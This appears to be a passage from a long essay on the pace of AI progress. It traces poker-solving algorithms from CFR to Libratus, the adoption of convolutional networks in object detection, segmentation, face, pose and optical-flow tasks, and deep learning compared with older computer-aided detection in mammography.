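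CFR's practical advantage over linear programming was that its memory use grew more slowly with the size of the game. A game with ten times as many information sets needs ten times as much memory with CFR, but about a hundred times as much with efficient linear programming.

A later version, CFR+, resets any negative total to zero after each round. In the example, B would start round 2 with totals of zero and end it with 2 for rock and 1 for scissors, so B would play rock only two thirds of the time in round 3. Tammelin, Burch and colleagues explain in *Solving Heads-up Limit Texas Hold'em* that ordinary regret matching cannot try an action again until new positive regret outweighs its accumulated negative regret, whereas CFR+ can return to the action as soon as it becomes useful. They could prove only the same worst-case limit on regret for CFR+ as for the ordinary version, but CFR+ was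 much faster in their tests.

### The size of the games solved

Linear programming could handle abstractions of around 10^7 game states, and by early 2007 other iterative methods had reached 10^10. CFR reached 1.65 × 10^12, which Zinkevich and colleagues describe as two orders of magnitude beyond earlier methods. The step from linear programming to the other iterative methods had been larger, at three orders of magnitude.

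The gain also looks much smaller when measured in information sets, the unit that Bowling and colleagues use in their chart of solved games. A game state specifies both players' cards, while an information set specifies only one player's. Increasing the number of buckets from five to ten in each of the four rounds gives each player 16 times as many sequences of buckets, so the number of game states grows by a factor of 256 but the number of information sets by only about 16.

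| Year | Method | Game | Information sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Linear programming | Rhode Island hold'em, a small research game | 3.94 million |
| 2007 | CFR | Abstraction of limit hold'em | 57.3 million |
| 2012 | CFR | Finer abstraction of limit hold'em | 38 billion |
| 2014 | CFR+ | Full limit hold'em, without duplicates | 13.8 trillion |

By this measure, the record grew 3.8-fold a year from 2005 to 2007 and 3.7-fold a year over the next five years. CFR seems to have kept an exponential trend going after linear programming ran out of memory. But the chart starts in 2003, so it offers little evidence of how fast the record was growing before CFR.

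The record grew faster in the last step, to CFR+, at about 19-fold a year. If the trend from 2005 to 2012 is exponential, CFR+ was two and a half years ahead of it, well short of a discontinuity. On a linear trend, it would be about 2,500 years ahead. The exponential trend is the sensible choice because the record had grown by a similar factor each year.

Computation accounts for a large part of the growth. Zinkevich and colleagues solved their largest abstraction in under 14 days on four processors (about 0.15 processor-years). Cepheus, the program that solved limit hold'em, took 900 processor-years, nearly 6,000 times as much, for a game with 240,000 times as many information sets. In the 2007 tests, the work grew in proportion to the number of information sets. If that held up to the full game, better algorithms and engineering, with some help from newer processors, cut the computation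 needed by a factor of about 40. Compression also cut the storage from 262 terabytes to 11. More recently, *GPU-CFR* (2026) reports an 80-fold speed-up on graphics processors.

Cepheus, a program that plays heads-up limit Texas hold'em, has an exploitability of 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per hand. Bowling and colleagues call the game "essentially solved" because a perfect opponent could play Cepheus for 70 years, at 200 hands an hour and 12 hours a day, and still not be confident of coming out ahead.

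### Bigger solutions, slower gains in play

The first CFR programs played clearly better than earlier ones. In the 2007 tests, the largest CFR strategy beat a version of PsOpti by 55 mbb. A program built with a rival iterative method had already beaten the same version by 28 mbb, so CFR accounted for roughly half of the improvement. The largest CFR strategy won by only 20 mbb against a CFR strategy computed from an abstraction with 1/256 as many states.

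Polaris, the University of Alberta's CFR program, played limit hold'em against the professionals Phil Laak and Ali Eslami in July 2007. It won one of four sessions, tied one and lost two. *Robust Strategies and Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, 2007) puts the humans' overall margin at 10 mbb over 4,000 hands. An improved Polaris played six professionals in 2008, with three wins, two losses and a tie.

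These results are often told as a defeat followed by a breakthrough, but the matches were too short to support that. Zinkevich and colleagues estimate that a player who is better by 10 mbb needs over a million hands to be 95 percent certain of finishing ahead. Once Cepheus existed, Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017) could measure the older programs against an almost perfect opponent:

| Program | Year | Exploitability (mbb) | Loss to Cepheus (mbb) |
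|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 2003 | not measured | 74.9 |
| Polaris | 2007 | 275.9 | 26.2 |
| Polaris | 2008 | 235.3 | 22.2 |
| Hyperborean | 2009 | 440.8 | 18.9 |
| Hyperborean | 2011 | 106.0 | 8.0 |
| CFR-BR | 2012 | 37.1 | 9.2 |
| Cepheus | 2014 | 0.986 | 0 |

Polaris had improved by only about 4 mbb between its two matches. From 2007 to 2014, the largest solved game grew more than 100,000-fold, which improved results against Cepheus by about 26 mbb, half of what a professional considers a sizeable edge.

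Part of the reason is that an equilibrium strategy is not designed to exploit an opponent's weaknesses. Polaris could have lost 235 mbb in 2008 to an opponent who knew its entire strategy, but neither Cepheus nor a human in a short match plays like such an opponent. Equilibrium play also wins less from weak opponents than it could. One event in the 2007 computer competition ranked programs by total winnings. Alberta's CFR entry lost to nobody in that event but finished a very close second to another Alberta program, which had lost to three rivals but won more from the weakest ones.

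### No-limit poker

No-limit hold'em has more than 10^160 decision points, which programs compressed to about 10^14. In 2015 Claudico, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, played 80,000 hands against four top specialists and lost by 92 thousandths of a big blind per hand. Ganzfried (2015) notes in *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em* that the result was statistically significant at the 90 percent level but not at 95 percent. Claudico's strategy had taken several months to compute on 961 processor cores.

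Ganzfried, who helped build Claudico, traces some of its worst hands to bet sizes missing from the abstraction. Claudico treated such a bet as a nearby size that was in the abstraction. In one hand, it therefore acted as if it had put about 7,000 chips into the pot when it had put in close to 10,000. It folded, although it needed only a 25 percent chance of winning to justify calling. A larger abstraction narrows the gaps between bet sizes but cannot remove them.

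*DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) estimated how much this kind of play could lose. Leading abstraction-based programs could lose over 3,000 mbb to a fairly simple opponent with access to their probabilities, four times what they would have lost by folding every hand. In the same test, the opponent did not win against DeepStack.

DeepStack does not store a strategy for the whole game. Each time it has to act, it uses CFR to solve a small game that starts from the current situation and looks only a few actions ahead. Beyond that point, a neural network estimates what every possible hand is worth to each player. The team trained one such network on ten million random situations it had already solved. To stay consistent with its earlier play, DeepStack tracks how likely it would be to hold each hand, given its actions so far, and how much the opponent could expect to win with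 each possible hand. In late 2016, it beat 33 professionals by an average of 492 thousandths of a big blind (mbb) per hand over about 45,000 hands.

Libratus, also from Carnegie Mellon, played four specialists in January 2017 and won by an average of 147 mbb per hand over 120,000 hands. It followed a stored CFR strategy in the first two betting rounds. From the third round on, it solved a more detailed version of the rest of the hand that included its opponent's exact bet. Overnight, it computed responses to the early bet sizes that the humans had used most. Brown and Sandholm consider this a stronger result than DeepStack's, because DeepStack's opponents did not specialise in the two-player game and DeepStack's designers had not shown that it could beat earlier top programs.

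Tests by Libratus's developers show that its strength came from solving during play. With only the stored strategy from its long calculation before the match, Libratus was about level with Baby Tartanian8, the best earlier program, losing by 8 mbb with a margin of error of 15. When it also solved during play, it won by 63 mbb, with a margin of 28.

The change from a 92 mbb loss to a 147 mbb win took less than two years, but there is no earlier match against professionals to calculate a trend from. Still, the size of the solved game had clearly become a poor guide to playing strength, which improved when programs solved the right small part of the game at the right moment.

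### Arrival or invention

Regret matching came from outside poker. Tammelin and colleagues credit it to David Blackwell's work of 1956, while *Deep (Predictive) Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2025) credits it to the game theorists Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell in 2000. Poker programmers could not have used it directly, because on its own it needs a regret for every complete plan. Zinkevich and colleagues, most of them poker researchers, made it usable by splitting the regret among information sets, with hold'em as their test.

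PsOpti brought a general equilibrium-finding method into competitive poker in 2003, four years before CFR. CFR was therefore an invention within the field that method had created, not a replacement for hand-built systems. Some parts of the abstractions were still designed by hand. Zinkevich and colleagues grouped hands by a formula designed for poker, and Claudico's designers chose its bet sizes themselves.

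DeepStack is a better example of catch-up. Looking a few moves ahead and then using a learned evaluation had already worked in backgammon and Go. But nobody could apply this method soundly to poker without a way to re-solve part of a hand that gave the opponent no advantage, and Alberta's poker group published the basic technique for that only in 2014.

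## Convolutional networks in vision tasks beyond image classification

After 2012, vision researchers had a finished method to try on other tasks, whereas Go and poker programmers had to invent much of what they needed. The method was AlexNet, the convolutional network that won that year's ImageNet contest. It was unclear whether it would work on those other tasks. *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (Girshick, Donahue and colleagues, 2013) describes a vigorous debate at the contest's 2012 workshop about how far AlexNet's result would carry over to finding objects in cluttered photographs.

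### A hand-built detector of 2010

An object detector draws a box around each object and names its category. A leading design around 2010 was the deformable part model. It divided the image into small square cells and recorded how strongly the brightness in each cell changed in each of several directions, which is called a histogram of oriented gradients (HOG). A linear classifier then multiplied the numbers inside a window by learned weights and added them up. A high total meant the window probably contained a particular kind of object, such as a bicycle. The program repeated this at many positions and sizes.

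A rigid template works badly when an object bends or turns, so the model also had smaller templates for parts such as wheels:

score = match of the whole object + sum over parts of (match of the part − penalty for moving it)

The program put each part wherever it added most to the score. If a wheel template scored 5 in its usual place and 9 two cells to the left, with a penalty of 1 for the move, the program chose the left position and the wheel added 8. Training determined the weights, but specialists had designed the gradient features and the system of movable parts.

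The main test for detectors was the PASCAL VOC contest, which covered 20 categories such as cats, buses and chairs. A detector ranks its boxes by confidence. Precision is the share of boxes that are correct, and average precision is roughly the mean precision as one goes down the list and finds more of the true objects. The contest score is the mean of the average precisions for all categories.

On the 2010 test images, the deformable part model scored 33.4 percent. The best hand-built system, SegDPM, which also used information from a segmentation program and the rest of the scene, scored 40.4 percent. Girshick and colleagues describe progress from 2010 to 2012 as slow, with small gains from combining systems and modifying successful methods. In 2013, Grace also found steeply diminishing gains in percentage accuracy across machine learning, although progress on some vision tasks had recently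 sped up.

### What a convolutional layer computes

A convolutional layer moves a small grid of weights across an image. At each position, it multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it and adds the products. Here is a 4×4 image with a bright square in one corner, a 2×2 grid of weights, and the resulting 3×3 output:

| Image | Weights | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 0 9 9 | −1 1 | 0 18 0 |
| 0 0 9 9 | −1 1 | 0 9 0 |
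| 0 0 0 0 | | 0 0 0 |
| 0 0 0 0 | | |

In the middle of the top row, the weights lie over 0 and 9 in both rows of pixels, so the sum is −0 + 9 − 0 + 9 = 18. One row down, only one of the four weights lies over the bright square, and the sum is 9. Everywhere else the products cancel or are zero. These four weights therefore detect a vertical edge with the bright side on the right, in an image of any size.

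A real layer has dozens or hundreds of such grids, each with its own output map. The network sets negative values to zero, and after some layers it keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, so an edge that shifts by a pixel often gives the same result. The next layer applies its own grids to all the maps together, so it can respond to combinations of edges, such as corners or textures. By AlexNet's fifth and last convolutional layer, each unit depends on an area of 195×195 pixels, most of the 227×227 image.

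The first layer does much the same job as HOG. Girshick and colleagues note that it detects edges in various directions and contrasts between colours. Hand-built detectors passed such features almost directly to a classifier, whereas the network has several more learned layers in between. To find out what these layers respond to, the team ran about 10 million image regions through a network and looked at which activated each unit most. One unit responded to people, another to text, and another to both dog faces and arrays of dots.

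Features like these are useful for many tasks, so a network trained on one set of images can help with another. Researchers first *pretrain* the network on a large labelled set, usually ImageNet. They can then feed its internal values to a simple new classifier, or *fine-tune* the network by continuing to train it on a smaller set for the new task.

### R-CNN and object detection

Girshick and colleagues called their detector R-CNN (regions with convolutional network features). It works in five steps:

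1. A hand-built program called selective search groups similar neighbouring pixels and proposes about 2,000 regions that might contain an object.
2. R-CNN stretches or squeezes each region to 227×227 pixels.
3. A pretrained and fine-tuned network turns each region into 4,096 numbers.
4. A linear classifier for each category scores these numbers, and R-CNN drops boxes that overlap too much with a higher-scoring one.
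5. A small regression model corrects the edges of each remaining box.

R-CNN scored 53.7 percent on the 2010 test images, 13.3 points more than SegDPM. The prior trend is uncertain. If hand-built systems took three years, from 2010 to 2013, to gain the seven points between the deformable part model and SegDPM, they improved by 2.3 points a year. If we allow one year between SegDPM and R-CNN, R-CNN was a little under five years ahead of that trend. The jump would be a discontinuity only if the earlier rate had been about 1.2 points a year or less.

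Even this overstates the first step. The paper appeared in November 2013, and its authors substantially improved the method for the 2014 conference version. They corrected the boxes, which added 3.5 points, and included a margin of surrounding image in each region, which added 3 to 5 points in pilot tests. They also raised the learning rate in fine-tuning. The original version therefore probably scored no more than about 47, which would put its lead over SegDPM at roughly half the final lead or less.

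### Where R-CNN's gain came from

The team also tested versions of R-CNN with different parts on the 2007 test images:

| System | Mean average precision (%) |
|---|---|
| Deformable part model | 33.7 |
| R-CNN, pretrained only, last convolutional layer | 44.2 |
| R-CNN, pretrained only, next layer | 46.2 |
| R-CNN, fine-tuned | 54.2 |
| R-CNN, fine-tuned, with box correction | 58.5 |
| The same with a 16-layer network from 2014 | 66.0 |

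The network had half of its 24.8-point lead over the deformable part model before it trained on any PASCAL images. Fine-tuning added 8 points and box correction added 4.3. The deeper network, from a different group, then added 7.5 points in about a year, equal to more than a quarter of the earlier gain.

The second row supports the idea that the network's early layers are general. The features in that row use only 6 percent of the network's weights, yet they beat the hand-built model by more than ten points. Fine-tuning improved them by only about 3 points, compared with 7 to 10 for later layers, which suggests that most of the adaptation to a new task happens late in the network. Under 1 percent of the 2007 test images had near-duplicates in the ImageNet training data, so copied photographs do not explain the result.

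These tests do not show how much pretraining helped, because every version was pretrained. In *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition*, Agrawal, Girshick and Malik (2014) found that a large network can learn from scratch with a surprisingly modest amount of data. Pretraining still improved its performance significantly, and longer pretraining helped more.

R-CNN was a *hybrid system*, which replaces some parts of a hand-built design with learned components and keeps the rest. R-CNN mainly kept the region proposals. An older system from the University of Amsterdam had used the same proposals with SIFT features and scored 35.1 percent on the 2010 images, barely more than the deformable part model. R-CNN without box correction scored 50.2 percent. Since both systems used the same proposals, the gain of about 15 points came from changing the features and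 classifier.

But the region proposals were important in making the network usable. A rival team trained a network to locate objects directly and scored 30.5 percent on the 2007 images, less than the deformable part model. In the ImageNet detection contest of 2013, most of the entries R-CNN later outperformed also used convolutional networks, and their results varied greatly. Small choices also affected accuracy, and Girshick and colleagues lost 5 points when they changed how much a region could overlap an object and still count as a negative example.

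Detectors did not depend on proposals for long. Selective search took about two seconds per image, according to *Object Detection with Deep Learning* (2018), and many of its regions were redundant. In *R-CNN minus R* (2015), Lenc and Vedaldi replaced it with the same fixed set of boxes for every image and still got what they call an excellent detector. The network could by then supply the geometric information that selective search had provided.

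### Ready-made features

In March 2014, Razavian, Azizpour and colleagues tested a minimal form of transfer in *CNN Features off-the-shelf*. They downloaded OverFeat, a network trained on ImageNet, and left it unchanged. For each new task, they trained a linear classifier on 4,096 values from one of the network's late layers. In a stronger version, they used 16 cropped, rotated and mirrored copies of each image and rescaled the features.

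| Task | Best hand-built system | Plain network features | Stronger version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects in PASCAL photographs | 71.1 | 73.9 | 77.2 |
| Indoor scenes | 64.0 | 58.4 | 69.0 |
| Bird species | 56.8 | 53.3 | 61.8 |
| Flower species | 80.7 | 74.7 | 86.8 |
| Attributes of people, such as "has glasses" | 69.9 | 70.8 | 73.0 |
| Attributes of objects, such as "is furry" | 73.7 | 89.0 | 91.5 |

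(The measures differ between tasks, but a higher number is always better.)

The plain features lost on three of the six tasks, and the stronger version won on all of them. Some hand-built systems had extra help. The best bird classifier used the labelled positions of body parts, and the best flower classifier separated the flower from its background. A single downloaded network with a little preparation did better than years of separate work on each task, which is strong evidence that these domains were lagging by early 2014.

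Image retrieval was a partial exception. The task is to find other pictures of the same building or object in a large collection, and researchers had developed SIFT-based methods specifically for it. The network features scored slightly higher on three collections. They scored lower on sculptures, at 42.3 against 45.4, and much lower on Oxford buildings, at 68.0 against 81.7. Razavian and colleagues also excluded methods that check whether matching points fit together geometrically, which they expected to outperform the network.

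### Segmentation, faces and human pose

Semantic segmentation assigns a category to every pixel in an image. The usual score for each category is the number of pixels in both the prediction and the correct answer, divided by the number in either, and these scores are averaged over categories. If a program labels 80 pixels "cat", the correct answer labels 100, and 60 are in both, the score for cats is 60 ÷ 120, or 50 percent.

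The first attempt at segmentation with R-CNN barely raised the record, scoring 47.9 percent on the 2011 PASCAL test against 47.6 percent for the best hand-built system. Girshick and colleagues consider this a likely tie. R-CNN still classified regions proposed by another hand-built program, and the team had not fine-tuned it for segmentation. A hybrid system from 2014 reached 52.6 percent.

The large gain came in November 2014 with *Fully Convolutional Networks for Semantic Segmentation* (Long, Shelhamer and Darrell, 2014), which eliminated proposals. The last layers of a classification network normally merge the whole image into one list of scores. Long and his colleagues converted these layers into convolutional ones, so that the network produced a coarse grid of scores, which further layers enlarged to the size of the image. They also added connections from earlier layers to recover fine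 detail. The network scored 62.7 percent and cut the time per image from about 50 seconds to under a fifth of a second.

The design needed a better network than AlexNet to beat the hand-built system. On the 2011 validation images, a version built on AlexNet scored 39.8, against 46.4 for the hand-built system, while a version built on the 16-layer network scored 56.0. Long and colleagues used fewer training images in this test, but the full set added only 3.4 points to the 16-layer version. A team that had the idea in 2012 would probably have lost to the hand-built system. Fine-tuning also mattered, as the score was 59.4 when Long and colleagues adjusted every layer and 45.4 when they adjusted only the last.

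Scores kept rising after the jump. In the journal version, Shelhamer, Long and Darrell (2016) reported 67.2 percent on the 2012 test, up from 62.2 percent in the original paper.

In face verification, a program decides whether two photographs show the same person. *DeepFace* (Taigman, Yang and colleagues, 2014) reached 97.35 percent accuracy on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard set of celebrity photographs, close to the human score of 97.53. The best earlier method, which used hand-designed features, had scored 96.33. By this measure DeepFace was not a jump, though it is often cited as a breakthrough. Methods with hand-designed features had raised the record from 93.30 in 2012 to 96.33 in 2013, which cut the error by 45 percent in a year, and DeepFace cut it by a further 28 percent.

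Scores so close to the human level leave little room for improvement, but the results were different on a harder test that used pairs of YouTube videos. Four hand-built methods published in 2013 all scored between 78.9 and 79.7 percent on it, while DeepFace scored 91.4 percent.

DeepFace also trained on far more data than the previous record holder, with 4.4 million labelled photographs from Facebook compared with about 100,000. When Taigman and colleagues trained the network on a tenth of their photographs, its error rate at identifying people more than doubled, from 8.7 to 20.7 percent.

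DeepFace kept an elaborate hand-built alignment step. Before the network processed a face, another program located 67 points on it, fitted a three-dimensional model, and warped the picture to a frontal view. Without any alignment, the network's accuracy on the celebrity photographs was 87.9 percent, lower than the 91.4 percent achieved by combining alignment with simple hand-designed features and no network.

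The gain was smaller in human pose estimation, which locates joints such as elbows and knees. Earlier systems modelled the body as a set of connected parts. *DeepPose* (Toshev and Szegedy, 2013) instead used a network much like AlexNet to predict the coordinates of every joint, then used further networks to correct each position from a close-up. It found 61 percent of limbs across four difficult limb types in a set of sports photographs, against 59 percent for the best earlier system, which was scored on a slightly looser measure. The first network alone found only 54 percent.

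The gain was larger on film stills, where DeepPose detected 15 percentage points more elbows and 20 points more wrists than the next best method. On the sports photographs, it did best when a rough position was enough. When predictions had to fall close to the true position, it was about level with an earlier system on legs and slightly worse on arms.

### Optical flow

Optical flow is the apparent motion of each pixel from one video frame to the next. Hand-built methods search for a motion field that matches similar pixels while keeping the motion smooth across neighbouring pixels. The usual error measure is the average distance, in pixels, between each pixel's predicted and true end points.

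Convolutional networks did not at first beat hand-built methods at estimating motion between frames. *FlowNet* (Fischer, Dosovitskiy et al., 2015) trained two networks to predict the motion directly from a pair of frames. On the harder version of Sintel, a test made from an animated film, their best error was 7.22 pixels, even after a hand-built method had refined the output, compared with 6.29 for EpicFlow, a leading hand-built method. FlowNet's main advantage was speed. Without that refinement, it took about a tenth of a second per pair, compared with 16 seconds for EpicFlow, although the two ran on different kinds of processor.

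One obstacle to training networks for optical flow was a lack of data, because people can't mark the exact motion of every pixel in a real video the way they can label a photograph. Sintel had 1,041 training image pairs, and KITTI, a set of driving scenes, had 194. Pretraining on ImageNet was a less obvious remedy than in detection, because optical flow depends more on matching points between two images than on recognising what they show. To get more data, Fischer and colleagues generated 22,872 artificial pairs by moving pictures of chairs across photographs. On held-out chair images, their networks beat every hand-built method they tested, with an error of 2.19 against 2.94 for EpicFlow.

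In December 2016, *FlowNet 2.0* (Ilg, Mayer and colleagues, 2016) roughly matched the hand-built methods. Its error on the harder Sintel test was 5.74, against 5.81 for the hand-built FlowFields, and it ranked first on the 2015 KITTI test among methods that used a single camera. It was still clearly behind on Middlebury, a set with mostly small motions. Changing only the training data and schedule removed about 25 to 30 percent of the original networks' error. Training worked best on the simple chairs first and then on more realistic three-dimensional scenes. Much of FlowNet's early deficit thus came from poor training, which would have been hard to know in 2015.

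Another large improvement came from warping, a standard technique in hand-built methods that dates back to 1981. Ilg and colleagues added a second network to correct the first network's estimate. On Sintel's easier training images, this alone raised the error from 3.79 to 4.29. The error fell to 2.93 when they first warped the second frame back by the estimated motion, so that the second network only had to estimate the remaining motion.

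Networks took a clear lead in optical flow in September 2017, five years after AlexNet. *PWC-Net* (2017) reports better results than all published methods on the harder Sintel test and the 2015 KITTI test, with a network about 17 times smaller than FlowNet 2.0. The network starts from a coarse version of the images and refines its estimate at higher resolutions. At each step, it warps the second image's features and compares them with the first's. This design follows classical principles of optical flow, and *Models Matter, So Does Training* (2018) points out that the warping and comparison steps have no learned weights.

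## Deep learning and computer-aided detection in medical imaging

Hospitals were already using hand-built vision programs when AlexNet appeared. These computer-aided detection (CAD) programs marked suspicious spots on medical images for a doctor to check, mainly on mammograms, which are X-ray images of the breast. By 2008, American radiologists used CAD for three quarters of screening mammograms (Rao, Levin and colleagues, 2010, *How widely is computer-aided detection used in screening and diagnostic mammography?*). Convolutional networks overtook this kind of software on test images in 2016, but the first full results from a large randomised trial of the new software came only in 2026.

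### How the older software worked

Kooi, Litjens and colleagues (2017), in *Large scale deep learning for computer aided detection of mammographic lesions*, compared a network with a strong hand-built CAD system. AuntMinnieEurope's *New neural network outperforms CAD for mammography* (2016) describes how the hand-built system worked:

1. A candidate detector scans the mammogram and computes five numbers for each location. Two respond to the centre of a compact mass, two to lines radiating outwards (a typical sign of cancer), and one records the size at which the response was strongest.
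2. Another program outlines each suspicious spot and calculates 74 features, which describe its contrast, texture, shape and surroundings.
3. A classifier, trained on tumours that biopsies had confirmed, turns the features into a score.

Commercial products then marked the image wherever the score passed a threshold. They also searched for microcalcifications, tiny calcium deposits that can be an early sign of cancer. *Expanding Horizons* explains that in conventional software, a programmer had to define the shape and brightness of these deposits, so the program's accuracy depended on how good that description was.

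American rules required radiologists to interpret the mammogram before looking at the CAD software's marks, and they could not dismiss a finding just because the software had missed it. CAD was therefore supposed only to add findings. *Modern Breast Cancer Detection* summarises an early clinical study in which CAD increased the number of cancers found by 19.5 percent, while the share of women called back for more tests rose from 6.5 to 7.7 percent. The radiologists rejected 97.4 percent of the marks.

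Insurance payments helped CAD software spread. The US Food and Drug Administration approved CAD for mammograms in 1998, and Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, raised its payments for it in 2002. Health Imaging's *AIM* reports that use among Medicare patients rose from 4.8 percent in 2001 to 26.9 percent in 2003, when Medicare paid $19.13 per mammogram. Installation could cost more than $100,000, according to MD+DI's *Do Unproven CAD Tools Get the Benefit of Reimbursement?* (2010). At $19.13 each, a clinic would need about 5,200 mammograms to recover $100,000.

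### Sensitivity, specificity and area under the curve

*Sensitivity* is the share of people with a disease whom a test flags. *Specificity* is the share of people without the disease whom it correctly leaves unflagged. Suppose 10,000 women have a mammogram and 50 of them have breast cancer, which is a realistic rate for screening. With a sensitivity of 84 percent and a specificity of 92 percent, the results are:

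| | Called back | Not called back | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 42 | 8 | 50 |
| No cancer | 796 | 9,154 | 9,950 |
| Total | 838 | 9,162 | 10,000 |

Only 5 percent of the women called back after screening have cancer. Because so few of the women screened have the disease, even a small loss of specificity causes many more false alarms. If specificity fell by three points and sensitivity rose by four, screening 10,000 women would find two more cancers, but about 300 more healthy women would be called back.

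When a program gives each image a score, lowering the threshold for a positive result raises sensitivity but also the false-positive rate. Plotting sensitivity against the false-positive rate at every threshold gives a curve, and the *area under the curve* (AUC) summarises it in one number. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen image with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen image without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC doesn't depend on how common the disease is, so a program with an excellent AUC can still produce mostly false alarms in screening, where the disease is rare.

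### What CAD did in practice

In 2007, a team led by Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, published the first large study of CAD in ordinary clinics. AuntMinnie's *NEJM study pans CAD, draws attention and criticism* reports that the study covered more than 222,000 women at 43 facilities in three states from 1998 to 2002. Seven of the facilities adopted CAD during that time. Their specificity fell from 90.2 to 87.2 percent, and their biopsy rate rose by about 20 percent. Sensitivity rose from 80.4 to 84.0 percent, but chance could explain that change. Radiologists found 4.15 cancers per 1,000 mammograms before CAD and 4.20 after.

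These results were open to doubt because only 156 women screened with CAD had cancer and the radiologists were new to the software. Muralidhar, Haygood and colleagues (2008) replied in *Computer-Aided Detection of Breast Cancer* by citing a review of 231,221 mammograms that favoured CAD.

A larger study, led by Constance Lehman and published in 2015, addressed several of the objections. The Hospitalist's *Rescind Medicare coverage of CAD* reports that it covered 625,625 digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009. Sensitivity was 85.3 percent with CAD and 87.3 percent without it. Specificity was 91.6 percent with CAD and 91.4 percent without it, and the detection rate was 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women in both groups. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with the software made no difference. Among the 107 radiologists who worked both with and without CAD, sensitivity was 83.3 percent with it and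 89.6 percent without it. Lehman's team did not assign CAD at random, so radiologists may have used it on harder cases, but a large benefit would probably still have shown up.

*Artificial intelligence and machine learning in cancer imaging* notes that commercial CAD consistently had higher sensitivity than radiologists on test sets with an unusually large share of cancers. It attributes CAD's later disappointing results to its one or two false marks per case. Among 1,000 screened women, radiologists would find most of the five or so cancers unaided. If CAD revealed one more, they would have to pick it out from among 1,000 to 2,000 false marks.

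CAD looked better when it replaced a second reader. Many European programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram, while American clinics usually have one. In a British randomised trial, *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography*, one reader with CAD found 198 of 227 cancers and two readers without it found 199. The single reader called back slightly more women, 3.9 percent compared with 3.4. The older software therefore had some use, though it seems to have added little for an American radiologist working alone.

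### Networks against the older software

Kooi and colleagues made one of the few direct comparisons between a network and a hand-built system. They trained both on about 45,000 images and tested them on 18,180 more, which contained 271 malignant lesions. The network was more accurate at low-sensitivity thresholds and about as accurate as the hand-built system at high-sensitivity ones. Adding hand-designed features, especially those describing a spot's location and surroundings, improved the network a little.

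This comparison tests only part of the system, because both versions used the same hand-built candidate detector to find suspicious spots. The winning version was therefore a hybrid, like R-CNN with its hand-built region proposals. The network was also given only a small patch around each spot, which explains why information about the rest of the breast helped.

The gain was smaller in *Discrimination of Breast Cancer with Microcalcifications on Mammography by Deep Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2016). A partly automated program first outlined and described the microcalcifications. A deep model then classified 87.3 percent of lesions correctly, compared with 85.8 percent for a support vector machine, an older general-purpose classifier. With information about masses alone, both classified 61.3 percent correctly.

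A full detector gives a better idea of the possible gain. By the mid-2010s, the best hand-built systems had levelled off, finding 90 percent of masses with one false mark per image. In *Detecting and classifying lesions in mammograms with Deep Learning*, Ribli, Horváth and colleagues (2017) adapted a successor of R-CNN and found 90 percent of malignant lesions with 0.3 false marks per image. The apparent threefold reduction in false marks is only a rough guide, because the test collections were different and theirs was small. Their network had an AUC of 0.95 on that collection but 0.85 in a large international contest, where it finished second.

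In the CAMELYON16 contest, teams trained programs on 270 microscope slides of lymph nodes from women with breast cancer, then used them to find cancer that had spread to the nodes in 129 other slides. Of the 32 entries, 25 used convolutional networks, and these took all the top places. The best had an AUC of 0.994. Eleven pathologists who had about two hours for all 129 slides averaged 0.810, while one who took 30 hours reached 0.966. Time pressure therefore accounts for much of the gap between the best network and the eleven pathologists.

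### Networks against doctors

Most of the famous studies did not test the older software. In 2016 Varun Gulshan and colleagues at Google trained a network to detect diabetic retinopathy, damage that diabetes causes to the retina, using 128,175 photographs graded by 54 eye doctors. The network's AUC was 0.991 and 0.990 on two separate test sets. The majority verdict of at least seven ophthalmologists served as the correct answer. At one threshold on the larger set, the network had a sensitivity of 97.5 percent and a specificity of 93.4 percent. The design was strong because the test sets were large and only a minority of the photographs showed serious disease.

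In 2017, Andre Esteva and colleagues at Stanford took a network pretrained on ImageNet, fine-tuned it on about 129,000 images of skin conditions, and compared it with 21 dermatologists. On three tests of between 111 and 135 images each, its AUC ranged from 0.91 to 0.96, and it did better than most of the dermatologists. Biopsies had confirmed every diagnosis in the tests, which made the answers reliable but limited the tests to lesions that someone had already thought worth a biopsy.

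CheXNet, another Stanford team's network for reading chest X-rays, had weaker evidence behind it. The team compared it with four radiologists on 420 images, using the F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of positive answers that are correct. CheXNet scored 0.435 for pneumonia and the radiologists averaged 0.387, although one of them scored 0.442. The radiologists saw only a single frontal view and no patient history, unlike in a hospital.

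In 2020, Scott McKinney and colleagues at Google came closer to real screening by running a network on past mammograms from 25,856 British and 3,097 American women and comparing its results with the radiologists' original decisions. The network reduced false positives by 1.2 percentage points in Britain and 5.7 in the United States. It also reduced missed cancers by 2.7 and 9.4 points, respectively. The British figures compare the network with the first of two readers, not with the final decision.

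These studies all used old or specially collected images. Radiologists may read differently when no patient's treatment depends on the answer, and a collection rich in cancers makes false alarms, which mattered so much for CAD, look rarer than they would be in practice. A network may also learn to recognise a hospital instead of a disease. John Zech and colleagues showed this in 2018 with a network for detecting pneumonia. Its AUC was 0.931 on new X-rays from the two hospital systems that had supplied its training data, but 0.815 on X-rays from a third. Another of their networks could tell almost perfectly which hospital an X-ray came from. Since pneumonia was far more common at one hospital than another, a network could improve its pneumonia predictions just by recognising the hospital.

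McKinney's team partly addressed the worry about new hospitals. A version of their program trained only on British mammograms produced 3.5 points fewer false positives and 8.1 points fewer missed cancers than the American radiologists, though these gains were mostly smaller than those of the version also trained on American data. For retinopathy, a different program passed a prospective trial of 900 patients at ten American primary care sites, with a sensitivity of 87.2 percent and a specificity of 90.7 percent. Critics were right that the early studies left much unresolved, but their criticism did not apply equally to every task.

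The networks could also complement doctors. *Deep Neural Networks Improve Radiologists' Performance in Breast Cancer Screening* (2019) compared a network with 14 readers, who each examined 720 mammograms. The network was about as accurate as experienced radiologists, and the average of its estimate and a radiologist's was more accurate than either alone.

### Trials in breast screening

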